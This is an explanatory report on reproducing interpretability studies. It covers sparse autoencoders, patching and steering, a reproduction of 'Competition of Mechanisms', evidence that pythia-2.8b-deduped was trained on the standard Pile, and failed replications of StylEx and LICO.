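# Reproducing interpretability papers when the released artifacts differ from the original setup

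## What it takes to repeat an interpretability result

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks. A large language model, for example, takes in text and generates more through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the weights, the numbers that govern this arithmetic, and no engineer decides what each part of the network does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of explaining a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal.

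Interpretability researchers typically conclude that a model contains some internal structure that causes a behaviour. The structure may be a feature, a direction in activation space, or a circuit. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes on a given input, a feature is a pattern in them that goes with a recognisable concept, and a circuit is a set of components that carry out a task together. One well-known circuit lets GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It consists of 26 attention heads, the components that move information between words, grouped into seven classes by function. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) includes this circuit among ten established results that AI research agents have to replicate.

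### Sparse autoencoders, patching and steering

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units of explanation. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that they train on the activations of the model under study. Its encoder turns an activation vector *a* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions:

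a ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training minimises the error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on non-zero entries; some variants instead keep only a fixed number of the largest entries. Each entry with its direction is a feature, and the full set of features is the dictionary. The list of entries is long because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a model may represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, provided few are active at once. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One feature in these SAEs responds to comparative adjectives and adverbs, so on the phrase "taller than" its entry would be large and most of the others zero.

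Activation patching tests whether a component carries information that a behaviour depends on. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks how the output changes. For example, the sentence about the drink should be completed with "Mary", but a variant in which Mary does the giving should be completed with "John". If copying one head's output from the original run into the variant run moves the prediction back towards "Mary", that head carries some of the relevant information. A common measure of the effect is (patched − variant) / (original − variant), where each term is the difference between the model's scores for the two names. It is 0 when the copied activation leaves that difference unchanged and 1 when it fully restores the original difference.

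Steering adds a chosen direction *v* to the activations *a* while the model runs, so that *a* becomes *a* + α*v*. An experimenter might subtract the average activation on rude replies from the average on polite ones and add the difference as the model writes. If the replies become more polite, the direction has a causal effect on tone. The effect depends heavily on the strength α, since a small value may change nothing and a large one usually ruins the text, and on the layer and words at which the experimenter adds the direction.

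### Why the claim depends on particular weights

Most claims in machine learning are about a method, for example that training a model in a certain way will produce roughly a certain score on a benchmark. Another team can train a new model with entirely different weights and still expect about the same score. Some evidence supports this expectation. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, interpret an earlier study of fifty training runs as a sign that language-model training is surprisingly stable when the starting weights and the order of the data change.

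Models' internal components are less stable. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that an attention head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so "head 7 in layer 5" may not correspond to anything comparable in a second model, even one with the same architecture and training data. Heads that behave similarly can also appear in different layers. Trott examined Pythia, a family of open language models, in four sizes with nine random seeds each (a seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights). He looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, or word fragment. In nearly all runs they appeared at around training step 1,000, after some two billion tokens, and a single curve fitted the development of every model well (R² = 0.95). Their location varied much more. In the smallest model,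 they appeared in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so it remains unknown from this study whether they all serve the same function in the model.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that most circuit analysis covers a single model, and often a single checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. They note that when someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small, we typically do not know whether it also exists in the next larger GPT-2 or in a model trained with another random seed. Earlier work they cite found that the general mechanism was consistent across checkpoints and model sizes, but the components involved fluctuated. On that evidence, a claim such as "this neuron detects indirect objects" may be true of one set of weights but too specific to describe other checkpoints or models.

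SAEs add another source of the same problem, because the dictionary is itself a trained network with its own seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a unique partner in the other, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. On a layer of Pythia-160M the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features, and on Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, only 30%. Many of the unshared features were interpretable. So even if a paper describes a feature correctly, the feature may be missing from the next dictionary that someone trains on the same model.

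### What a full repeat needs

An artifact is anything released with a paper that others can run or inspect. The table lists what someone would need to repeat an interpretability study in full.

| Artifact | What goes missing without it |
|---|---|
| Final weights | Any direct check that the feature, circuit or direction is there. Another model can only show whether something similar arises elsewhere. |
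| Intermediate checkpoints | Tests of when a mechanism forms, or of whether it was still changing when training stopped. |
| Architecture and configuration | The meaning of layer and head numbers, and the means to rule out design differences as the cause of a different result. |
| Training data | The link between what the model saw and what it represents. |
| Data order and starting weights | The chance to change one thing at a time. A rerun ends at other weights for reasons unrelated to the question. |
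| Training length | Assurance that the rerun did not stop before the mechanism formed or continue until it changed. |
| Trained dictionary | The named features themselves. A new SAE on the same model may lack them. |
| Analysis code | The many small decisions that the text of a paper omits. |
| Prompts | The cases on which the effect appeared, including the contrasting prompts for patching. |
| Intervention settings | A way to tell a missing effect from a badly chosen layer, position or strength. |

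When a paper leaves one of these settings unstated, it becomes a free parameter, which the replicator has to choose.

How much each gap matters can partly be measured. Bordt and Pawelczyk show what researchers can do when they have the original data order and starting weights. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, whose developers released everything, from the same starting weights and on the same batches, but altered 1.8% of the training tokens. The two models' losses rose and fell together from batch to batch, and the retrained model's accuracy on held-out questions was 55.2%, against 55.5% for the unaltered model. Researchers can then fairly safely attribute a difference between the two on a targeted task to the altered data.

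SAEs trained on different amounts of data can reconstruct activations about equally well but learn different features. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, and all of them reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference. Yet for one common SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million met Paulo and Belrose's criterion for a shared feature. In one moderately similar pair, the small-data feature responded to medical words and its counterpart to mathematical expressions and code. Lack of data may not explain the whole gap, because Paulo and Belrose found that well under half of features were shared even between runs on identical data. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a replicator's substitute SAE contains the original features.

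The analysis settings have a similar effect on circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes the search for a circuit as a set of eight choices: the objective, the way of knocking out a component, the source of the altered inputs, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt variant, the seed and the level of detail. Every option tested comes from a published implementation. Circuits found under different choices scored 0.27 on a measure of instability, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size, so they are more consistent than chance but far from interchangeable. The test covers one model and one task. For image classifiers, however, *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a procedure that repeats the search over many randomly thinned datasets. Independent runs produced circuits with a mean overlap of 97%, which suggests that at least the variation from the seed is avoidable.

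No count exists of how often released artifacts lead to a successful repeat of an interpretability result. The nearest is a study of AI research in general, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, AAAI 2025). The researchers took the ten most cited empirical AI articles from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, and excluded eight of the 30 because they could not get the data or hardware. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the remaining 22 and did not contact the original authors. Half of the 22 reproduced at least partly. Six reproduced fully, and five reproduced partly, meaning that at least one experiment agreed with the original and at least one did not. Another six failed, and five gave no result. The share that reproduced at least partly was 86% (six of seven) for articles with shared code and data, and 33% (five of 15) for those with only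 shared data.

These are small numbers; one more failure among the seven would lower 86% to 71%. Researchers who release code may also be more careful in other ways, and the study's design cannot separate the effect of that care from the effect of releasing code. Poor documentation did no visible harm when the code was available. In five articles, the dataset described did not match the version online, and none of the five reproduced. All four articles with unspecified random seeds did reproduce. That is roughly what one would expect for claims about performance, but there is no reason to expect a claim about feature 2,782 in a particular dictionary to hold under a different seed. The study is not specifically about interpretability, though its sample includes Zeiler and Fergus's 2014 article, known for its visualisations of what image networks detect. The team had no result from that article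 when the 40 hours ran out.

Gundersen and colleagues also worry about experiments on language models with closed code and training data, because outsiders may find the results almost impossible to reproduce.

### Reproduction, replication and conceptual replication

Sources use "replicability" and "reproducibility" inconsistently. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* for the 2026 European Conference on Information Retrieval (ECIR) defines replicability as a different team with the same experimental setup, and reproducibility as a different team with a different setup. It refers authors to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) guidelines for consistent usage, but it still uses the definitions from before ACM swapped the two terms, a change announced in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). Under the current ACM definitions, a different team reproduces a result with the original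 authors' artifacts and replicates it with independently developed ones. Gundersen and colleagues call their work a replication study but use "reproducibility" throughout, including where they had to write the code themselves.

From here on, this report follows ACM's current definitions, except that a replication may keep some of the original artifacts. Reproduction means repeating a study with its original artifacts, and replication means repeating it with some or all of them rebuilt or replaced. A partial replication tests only some of the original claims, or tests them under changed conditions.

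Conceptual replication goes furthest from the original, because it tests the same claim with a deliberately different setup. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated work by five earlier groups on how training data shapes behaviour, for example on how a model memorises text or how an attacker can plant a hidden trigger. They state explicitly that they can't replicate the experiments exactly because their model architecture is newer than those in the earlier papers, so they set out to assess whether the earlier findings hold. They reused the published code and data where they could, listed eight separate findings, and reported a verdict on each. All eight held, though two came from earlier work by Bordt himself.

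### Three scopes of claim

This approach worked because none of the eight findings was about one particular model. For example, the claim that rare tokens are easier to memorise than random ones can be tested on a model built after the claim was first made. Interpretability papers are often less clear about how widely a finding is meant to apply, so it helps to separate three scopes.

Confirming or refuting a claim about a specific model requires that model's weights, because the claim is that a particular structure exists in them and does a particular job.

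A general claim about a kind of model implies that a structure found in one such model will also appear in others. Trott treats the studied model as a sample and asks what population it represents, with each model defined by its architecture, starting weights and training data. He also asks what should carry over, which could be a component's function, when it forms, its position, its relations to other components, or its place in the geometry of the weights. The distinction matters because, in his own results, the timing carried over between seeds but the position did so only loosely. Trott accepts that generality wouldn't matter if interpretability aimed only to describe individual models, but he thinks most researchers in the field want general claims. Describing a single model is easier to justify when millions of people use it, because a fact about that model may be all that anyone needs.

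A claim about the method is a claim that a technique finds what it is supposed to find. It can be false even when every feature description is accurate. Biderman and colleagues point to work in which SAEs gave plausible interpretations of untrained networks with random weights, so a plausible interpretation does not by itself show that the technique found something the model learned.

If a team looks for a published steering direction in a different open model and finds no effect, the claim about the original model is unaffected, because nobody has retested that model. The result somewhat weakens the claim that the finding holds for similar models, provided the team has shown that its procedure can detect such a direction where one exists. The result means little for the method until someone determines whether the direction was absent or the method missed it.

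## Two cases in which the original weights were available

Both cases started from public weights, and the problems were in other artifacts. The first is a reproduction of a study of GPT-2 Small and Pythia, where the problem was with the prompts. The second is an attempt to find out whether EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, trained one of its models on the dataset named in the documentation.

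### A stored fact against a contradicting prompt

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied how a language model resolves a conflict between a fact it has stored and a statement in the prompt. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". GPT-2 Small favoured the copied word on 96% of 10,000 such prompts.

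To locate the choice inside the model, they used a method called logit inspection. At every position in the text, both models keep a running vector *x*, and each layer *l* adds two outputs to it:

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here *a* comes from the attention block, which contains the layer's attention heads, and *m* from the MLP block, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies *x* by a fixed matrix to get a logit, or score, for every word in its vocabulary. Logit inspection applies that matrix earlier, for example to the output of a single block, which gives

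Δ = logit("Google") − logit("Apple")

A positive Δ means that the block pushes towards copying. The method can mislead in early layers, as Ortu and colleagues acknowledge.

In GPT-2 Small, Δ was close to zero in layers 0 to 4. In later layers, attention blocks contributed more than MLP blocks. Head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 together supplied about 70% of the total contribution in favour of the fact. Both attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its score, but did little to raise the score of "Apple". Ortu and colleagues also reported that in early layers the fact is easiest to read off at the subject position ("iPhone"), and the false alternative at its own position.

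They then tested the two heads' causal effect by multiplying each head's attention from the last position to "Google" by five. This raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%. They chose the factor of five from four candidates because it produced the most factual answers, so these figures are best cases.

### What the reproducers received and what held

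*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study on the same public weights. The original code was available, but it was spread across several branches of the repository, and many scripts needed significant changes before they ran properly. The team merged the branches, rewrote the R plotting scripts in Python and fixed coding errors that had led to mismatched results. Final runs for the whole project took 57 hours of computing, and tests and failed runs took another 40.5.

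The prompts had a more serious fault. Ortu and colleagues reported keeping only prompts that the model completes correctly when the false statement is absent. This condition matters because a model that doesn't know who developed the iPhone has no stored fact to compete with the false statement. Dotsinski and colleagues found that 9,137 of the 10,000 Pythia prompts met the condition, but only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts did. They pooled the two sets, filtered them again for each model, and dropped prompts on which the model chose neither of the two words. This left 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 Small and 10,697 for Pythia-6.9B. Because the study used the original weights with a different set of prompts, it is, strictly speaking, partly a reproduction and partly a replication.

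The main findings held for GPT-2 Small. Δ stayed near zero in layers 0 to 4, then peaked at about 1.3 for attention blocks, in layers 7 and 9, compared with about 0.7 for MLP blocks. The specialised heads again attended to the false word and suppressed it. Boosting the two heads raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%, which is close to the original result even though many of the original prompts had failed the filter. Attention blocks also dominated in Pythia-6.9B, but Δ was smaller and spread over more layers, and there were more specialised heads.

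One claim, that the fact is stored at the subject position, failed for Pythia-6.9B. Dotsinski and colleagues saw no sign of this in their own results or in those Ortu and colleagues had published for that model. The fact was easiest to read off at the relation words ("was developed by"), especially the last one.

### Another model and other prompts

The rest of their paper extends the study, so negative results there help show how far the findings generalise, but they do not count against what Ortu and colleagues measured in the two original models.

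Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, is only slightly larger than Pythia-6.9B. It gave the factual answer on 15% of its prompts. One head clearly promoted the copied word, but no small group of heads stood out as promoting the fact. Switching off that head, or boosting the two strongest factual heads by a factor of five, only raised the share to at most 22%. Logit inspection showed almost nothing in the first 15 layers, and about half of the final scores appeared in the last layer. Llama may spread the computation over more heads, or logit inspection may miss the heads that matter. Dotsinski and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and deciding between them would require a second method.

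They also replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?". Without any intervention, GPT-2 Small then chose the fact on 49.8% of prompts, compared with 5% for the original wording. Some of this increase may come from selection, since the new set kept only questions that the model had answered correctly. Boosting the two heads raised the figure to 94%, but that percentage excludes prompts where the model gave a third answer, which now numbered over 1,300. Across all 4,329 prompts, the model chose the fact about 64% of the time. The many third answers fit the idea that the heads suppress the copied word, since suppressing "Google" does not ensure that the model answers "Apple".

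Even the opening word affected the result. Boosting the heads brought the factual share to 31% when "Review" replaced "Redefine", and to 50% when "Validate" did.

The most damaging extension concerns the topics of the prompts. Over half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles, computers or electronics. Nearly all of these asked which company makes a product, and the product's name usually began with the company's, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". The fact may therefore be readable at the subject position only because the prompt contains it there. For prompts about arts and entertainment, that position carried no strong signal for the fact. Boosting the two heads made factual answers the majority in only three topic categories, all about vehicles or technology. The measurement at the subject position therefore reproduces on GPT-2 Small, but it is doubtful that it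 shows where the model stores its knowledge. Rerunning only the original prompts would have confirmed the measurement without revealing this problem.

### Which data did EleutherAI use for pythia-2.8b-deduped?

Public weights identify the network a study analysed, but they do not show how it was trained. This matters for Pythia because EleutherAI trained each of the original eight sizes twice, once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Researchers compare the two versions to study the effect of repeated text, and they track circuits and other structures across each model's 154 checkpoints.

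Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a discrepancy while developing the test of model origin described in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. Language models give slightly higher probability to text they saw late in training. The test correlates a model's probabilities for training passages with the order in which a particular training run used them. Because developers shuffle their data, a model from an unrelated run should show no correlation. Although its name indicates deduplicated data, pythia-2.8b-deduped matched the training order of the standard Pile, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

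In *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, one researcher retrained the model to check whether the published checkpoints came from the standard Pile or the deduplicated Pile. The researcher ran training once on each dataset, starting both runs from the published step 0 checkpoint so that differences in starting weights could not affect the result. The run on the correct dataset should end up closer to the published checkpoints.

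Finding a sound starting point took some work because the Hugging Face site held five generations of the 2.8B models, and the standard version was corrupt in the latest three. In the newest generation, one set of the standard version's weight files was a copy of the deduplicated model at every step, so anyone who used those files to compare the two versions would have compared the deduplicated model with itself.

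The researcher used two measures of closeness. For parameter cosine similarity, one writes all the weights of each model as a single long list, θ for the rerun and θ′ for the published checkpoint, and computes

cos(θ, θ′) = θ·θ′ / (‖θ‖ ‖θ′‖)

The cosine similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are orthogonal. The other measure is the L2 distance ‖θ − θ′‖, which also reflects differences in size. Early in training, the cosine is always close to 1 because both models still resemble their common starting point, so it is informative only when compared across candidate datasets.

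EleutherAI split each batch of 1,024 text sequences across 64 GPUs. With fewer GPUs, each one has to process several small batches and add up their gradients before the weights change, which is called gradient accumulation. The table shows the L2 distance to the published 2.8B checkpoint for four setups with the same total batch size.

| GPUs | Sequences per GPU at a time | Accumulation steps | Trained on standard Pile | Trained on deduplicated Pile |
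|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 A40 | 8 | 8 | 2.36 | 2.63 |
| 8 A40 | 8 | 16 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
| 8 A40 | 4 | 32 | 3.75 | 3.93 |
| 8 A100 | 16 | 8 | 2.69 | 3.01 |

The standard Pile came closer to the original weights in all four set-ups. In the best one, the cosine was 0.999994 for the standard Pile and 0.999992 for the deduplicated one. These differences are small, and changing the hardware set-up changed the distance more than changing the dataset did, so the datasets can be compared only within a row. The four rows are not independent tests, because they share a starting point and the same two datasets. The write-up does not give the training step at which the researcher took these measurements.

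As a control, the researcher ran the same comparison on pythia-70m-deduped, whose label nobody had questioned. The deduplicated Pile came closer, with a distance of 113 at step 1,000 compared with 122 for the standard Pile. This makes the result more convincing, because it shows that the method can favour the deduplicated Pile when that is the documented dataset, at least for a much smaller model.

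Another result from the 70M model shows that a wrong shuffle can increase the distance as much as a wrong dataset. At step 128, the distance was 3.89 for the deduplicated Pile, 5.06 for the standard Pile, and 5.14 for deduplicated text shuffled by a different procedure. The retraining evidence alone therefore can't rule out some unusual preparation of the deduplicated data. Kuditipudi and colleagues' test makes that unlikely, because it detects the order of the standard run specifically.

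### Why the reruns did not match exactly

None of the reruns reproduced the published weights bit for bit. For the 70M model, the researcher had the starting weights, the documented data and the original software versels. Even so, the distance between the rerun's weights and the published ones grew from 0.06 at step 8 to 113 at step 1,000, by which point their cosine similarity had dropped to 0.93.

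Rounding is a likely reason. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. In single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Gradient accumulation changes how the additions are grouped, and later training steps can amplify the differences. The researcher took this explanation from Claude, Anthropic's language model, and did not test it.

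The write-up ranks gradient accumulation as the most important factor, but its measurements don't clearly support that ranking. On eight GPUs, reducing the accumulation steps from 32 to 16 brought the rerun much closer to the original. Reducing them from 16 to 8 by giving each GPU larger batches changed almost nothing, and the distance fell further only with 16 GPUs. The number of GPUs may therefore matter in its own right. Other factors had little effect. A40 and A100 GPUs gave the same distance to two decimal places, as did two implementations of attention, and newer versions of PyTorch and CUDA changed it by at most 0.02.

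Bordt and Pawelczyk's rerun of OLMo-2-1B suggests that a model's weights can drift without changing its behaviour much, but this drift can still invalidate a claim about a particular head or neuron.

### Status of the finding and what depends on it

The researcher calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive", which seems right for the retraining experiment. Together, the experiment and the earlier statistical test make it very probable that the label is wrong. EleutherAI does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied the mistake, though members of the group helped the researcher, confirmed the original software environment and began to fix the corrupt files. The model's page, EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b-deduped* (2023), listed the deduplicated Pile as its dataset. On the card for the smaller *Pythia-14M-deduped*, the group still states that all models were trained on exactly the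 same data in the same order.

Other labels in the suite may also be unreliable. According to Pythia Paths, an unofficial note, until February 2026 the repositories for the standard 14M and 31M models held models trained on deduplicated text. If so, a published comparison of random seeds at those sizes also varied the training data. The note partly conflicts with EleutherAI's card for the 14M model, according to which no standard version exists.

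A circuit found in the final weights of pythia-2.8b-deduped exists whichever dataset EleutherAI used, but conclusions about the effect of duplicated text are more vulnerable to a wrong dataset label. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes a way to detect whether a model has already seen a benchmark, and its design relies on standard and deduplicated Pythia models at three sizes, including 2.8B. If the 2.8B model's "deduped" label is wrong, that pair could show no effect of deduplication even where one exists. The comparison is imperfect even with correct labels, because the deduplicated models also saw much of their text twice. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out that the deduplicated Pile has only about 207 billion tokens, while training ran for about 300 billion.

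Attempts to reproduce claims about training dynamics can also fail because no checkpoints were saved at the right steps. After step 1,000, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, too far apart to resolve a brief period in which the 160M model does worse than chance on the "Mary and John" task. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* therefore provides a new run with checkpoints every 50 steps through that period. Performance in the new run is lowest at step 2,850, but EleutherAI's original run used a different seed, so its low point may be at a different step.

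## Image-classifier explanations without the training code

The researcher who retrained Pythia had working training code and published checkpoints to compare the result with. When a paper proposes a new way of training a network but is released without working training code, replicators have to write the procedure from the paper's description. If the expected effect doesn't appear, the claim may be false or the rerun may be faulty.

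Two such replications, from 2022 and 2024, concern methods for explaining image classifiers, which are networks that assign pictures to categories. The 2022 replication was part of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, in which volunteers, many of them students, test the claims of published papers. The 2024 replication has much the same format.

### How StylEx works

*Explaining in Style* (Lang et al., 2021) introduces StylEx, a method for showing which visible attributes would change a classifier's decision. StylEx redraws the picture with one attribute altered and runs the classifier again. This can show whether larger pupils would make the classifier less confident that an animal is a cat, while a heat map can only mark the eyes as important.

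StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, an image generator that learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. An encoder turns an image *x* into a vector. StylEx appends the classifier's output C(*x*), converts the result into a long list of style coordinates, and generates a copy *x′* from them. The training loss has four parts:

loss = adversarial + regularisation + reconstruction + classifier

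The first two terms keep the pictures realistic and the generator smooth, and the third penalises differences between *x* and *x′*. The classifier term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between C(*x′*) and C(*x*). Without this term, the generator might leave out a small detail that the classifier relies on, such as a sign of disease in a retina.

A search procedure called AttFind then looks for the coordinates that matter. It starts with images that the classifier does not assign to some class *y*, shifts each coordinate *s* in each direction *d*, and records the change in the classifier's score for *y*:

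Δ[x, s, d] = C_y(shifted x) − C_y(x)

AttFind averages Δ over the images, discards coordinates that raise the score in both directions, and selects the remaining coordinate with the largest average. It then sets aside the images on which that change had a large effect and repeats the search on the rest.

Lang and colleagues measured how often changing up to ten attributes flipped the classifier's decision. For retinal images, the figure was 100% when the classifier took part in training and 0% when it did not. For diseased and healthy leaves, it was 91.2% and 58.2%. For the perceived age of faces, the only model they released, it was 93.9% and 93.0%, so including the classifier in training made almost no difference.

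### What the StylEx replicators could test

van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, had a notebook containing that model and AttFind, but no code for the architecture or training. The original author Oran Lang clarified the encoder's design and parts of the experimental setup, but could not share the training code because of internal dependencies.

The team worked out the architecture from the released parameters and rebuilt the original TensorFlow model in PyTorch. Copying the weights across was harder than expected, because the two frameworks pad images differently and have different default settings. After the team corrected for these differences, the classifier's probabilities differed only slightly from the original's. On 250 faces, AttFind selected the same top four attributes as in the paper: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair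 colour. For one face the paper prints a probability of 17%, while both the rebuilt classifier and the authors' notebook gave 39%. The port therefore did not cause this mismatch, which is between the paper and the released files.

Training a new model was much harder. Lang and colleagues had needed about a week on eight GPUs. The replicators used one GPU on Google Colab and a far easier task, telling handwritten 8s from 9s. They reduced the images from 256 to 32 pixels across, the latent vector from 512 to 32 dimensions, and training from 250,000 steps to 50,000, which took about nine hours. The reconstruction error tended to stay flat and then drop suddenly, and in some runs it had not dropped by step 50,000. One model converged, but the classifier that guided it labelled every image an 8, so the model was effectively trained without a classifier. The team ran out of time before they could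 apply AttFind to it.

| Claim | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training with the classifier produces classifier-specific attributes | Rebuilt training code, digits | No test, because the classifier gave the same answer for every image |
| AttFind finds attributes that affect the decision | Authors' weights, in the notebook and in PyTorch | Same top four attributes for perceived age |
| People can recognise the attributes | Images from the PyTorch port and from the authors | 94% correct for perceived gender (original 96%) and 97.8% for perceived age (original 98.3%) |
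| The method works in many domains | Rebuilt training code, digits | The model could redraw digits; nobody searched it for attributes |

The user study is less independent than it looks from its numbers, because some of the pictures came from the original authors. The team also says the gender pictures came from its PyTorch model, which is odd because the released model was for age.

van de Geijn and colleagues call StylEx "seemingly reproducible" given enough time. Their evidence supports something narrower, that AttFind works as described on the one released model. They did not test whether the classifier needs to take part in training, and the age model would have been a poor place to test it anyway. van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, a separate paper with the same title, also had to rewrite the training procedure, and trained reduced models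 on three datasets.

### LICO's two extra losses

Lei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LICO*, set out to improve saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels behind a decision. Ordinary training labels carry little information about how categories relate to each other. LICO therefore borrows the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained on a huge number of captioned images, and adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy loss (CE):

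loss = CE + α·MM + β·OT, with α = 10 and β = 1

The manifold-matching term (MM) compares distances. For a batch of images with features F₁, F₂ and so on, it computes

Pᵢⱼ = exp(−D(Fᵢ, Fⱼ)/τ) / Σₛ exp(−D(Fᵢ, Fₛ)/τ)

where D is a distance and τ a temperature that the network learns. Row *i* describes how close image *i* is to every image in the batch. A matrix Q does the same for the text prompts of the images' classes, and MM is the average KL divergence of P's rows from Q's. Images of two classes should thus end up close together if CLIP places their names close together.

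The optimal-transport term (OT) works within one image. It matches the image's feature maps fₙ to the tokens gₘ of its prompt at the lowest total cost:

OT = min over T of Σ Tₙₘ c(fₙ, gₘ)

Here c is the cost of pairing a feature map with a token, and T sets how much of each feature map goes to each token. After training, the text encoder is no longer needed.

Lei and colleagues scored saliency maps by insertion and deletion. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels that the map ranks highest, so a good map makes the class probability rise quickly. Deletion removes those pixels, so a good map makes the probability fall quickly. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, training with LICO's added losses raised the insertion score minus the deletion score from 40.2 to 42.0 for Grad-CAM, a common saliency method, and from 35.2 to 39.5 for its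 variant Grad-CAM++. Accuracy rose only from 76.13% to 76.27%, and the paper does not report the spread across runs. The baseline in the saliency comparison was a pre-trained ImageNet model, so the two networks may have differed in more than the added losses.

### Gaps in the LICO code

Fletcher, van der Klis and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility study of "LICO"*, emailed the original authors for more than four weeks. Some code appeared in the public repository after they pointed out that it was missing, but they never received a written reply.

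The available code lacked the training loop, the MM loss and two of the network designs. Fletcher and colleagues wrote the loop and the loss using the paper's description, along with the insertion and deletion measures. The paper didn't give the depth and width of the networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images in 10 and 100 categories, so they took these from earlier papers whose settings Lei and colleagues said they had followed.

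The code also contradicted the paper in places. The paper matches feature maps to individual prompt tokens, but the code reduced each class's prompt to a single vector. With one vector there is only one possible matching, so the OT term just pulls all the feature maps towards the same point. The team tried the released OT code and then wrote its own version from the paper's description, but neither reproduced the published results.

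They also noticed a possible flaw in the method. As τ grows, all entries of P and Q approach the same value and the MM loss goes to zero, so the network could reduce the loss without aligning anything. But fixing τ at 1 on CIFAR-10 did not help. Accuracy was 93.4%, compared with 93.5% with a learned τ and 93.6% without LICO.

### The numbers behind "mostly unable to reproduce"

The table compares accuracy without and with LICO. For the replication, the ± figures cover three runs.

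| Dataset | Original, without → with LICO | Replication, without → with LICO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13 → 76.27 | 49.75 → 48.18 (one run, 20% of the data) |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6 → 95.8 | 93.9 ± 0.13 → 93.6 ± 0.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.9 → 82.2 | 78.1 ± 0.66 → 77.3 ± 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 images | 32.3 → 35.5 | 28.5 ± 0.39 → 18.6 ± 1.64 |
| Imagenette (10 ImageNet classes) | not tested | 87.3 ± 0.74 → 86.8 ± 1.58 |

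Fletcher and colleagues write that LICO lowered accuracy in every case, but on the full CIFAR and Imagenette datasets the drops are about as large as the variation between runs. These results are better evidence that LICO didn't help than that it did harm. For CIFAR-100, if the ± figures are standard deviations, the 0.8-point drop has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which makes the published gain of 1.3 points unlikely in their setup.

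The large drop with 2,500 images is harder to dismiss. Lei and colleagues wrote that LICO consistently helps when data are scarce, but their own results for this setting fall from 23.7% to 21.4% for the second of their two networks.

LICO's saliency maps scored worse than the baseline's in nine of eleven combinations of dataset and saliency method. For example, the Grad-CAM score on ImageNet fell from 27.3 to 20.4. The team also measured how well the maps overlapped with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, which the original paper did not do. The overlap was 0.185 without LICO and 0.141 with it.

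A separate team, Bartak, Szewczyk and colleagues (2024), repeated the key experiments in *Reproducibility Study of "Languange-Image COnsistency"*, and their results did not support the original claims either. They add that the original evaluation favours non-robust models. This second failure makes it less likely that Fletcher and colleagues simply made a coding error. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that the original paper omitted a detail, since that could have misled both teams.

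### A wrong claim or an undertrained model?

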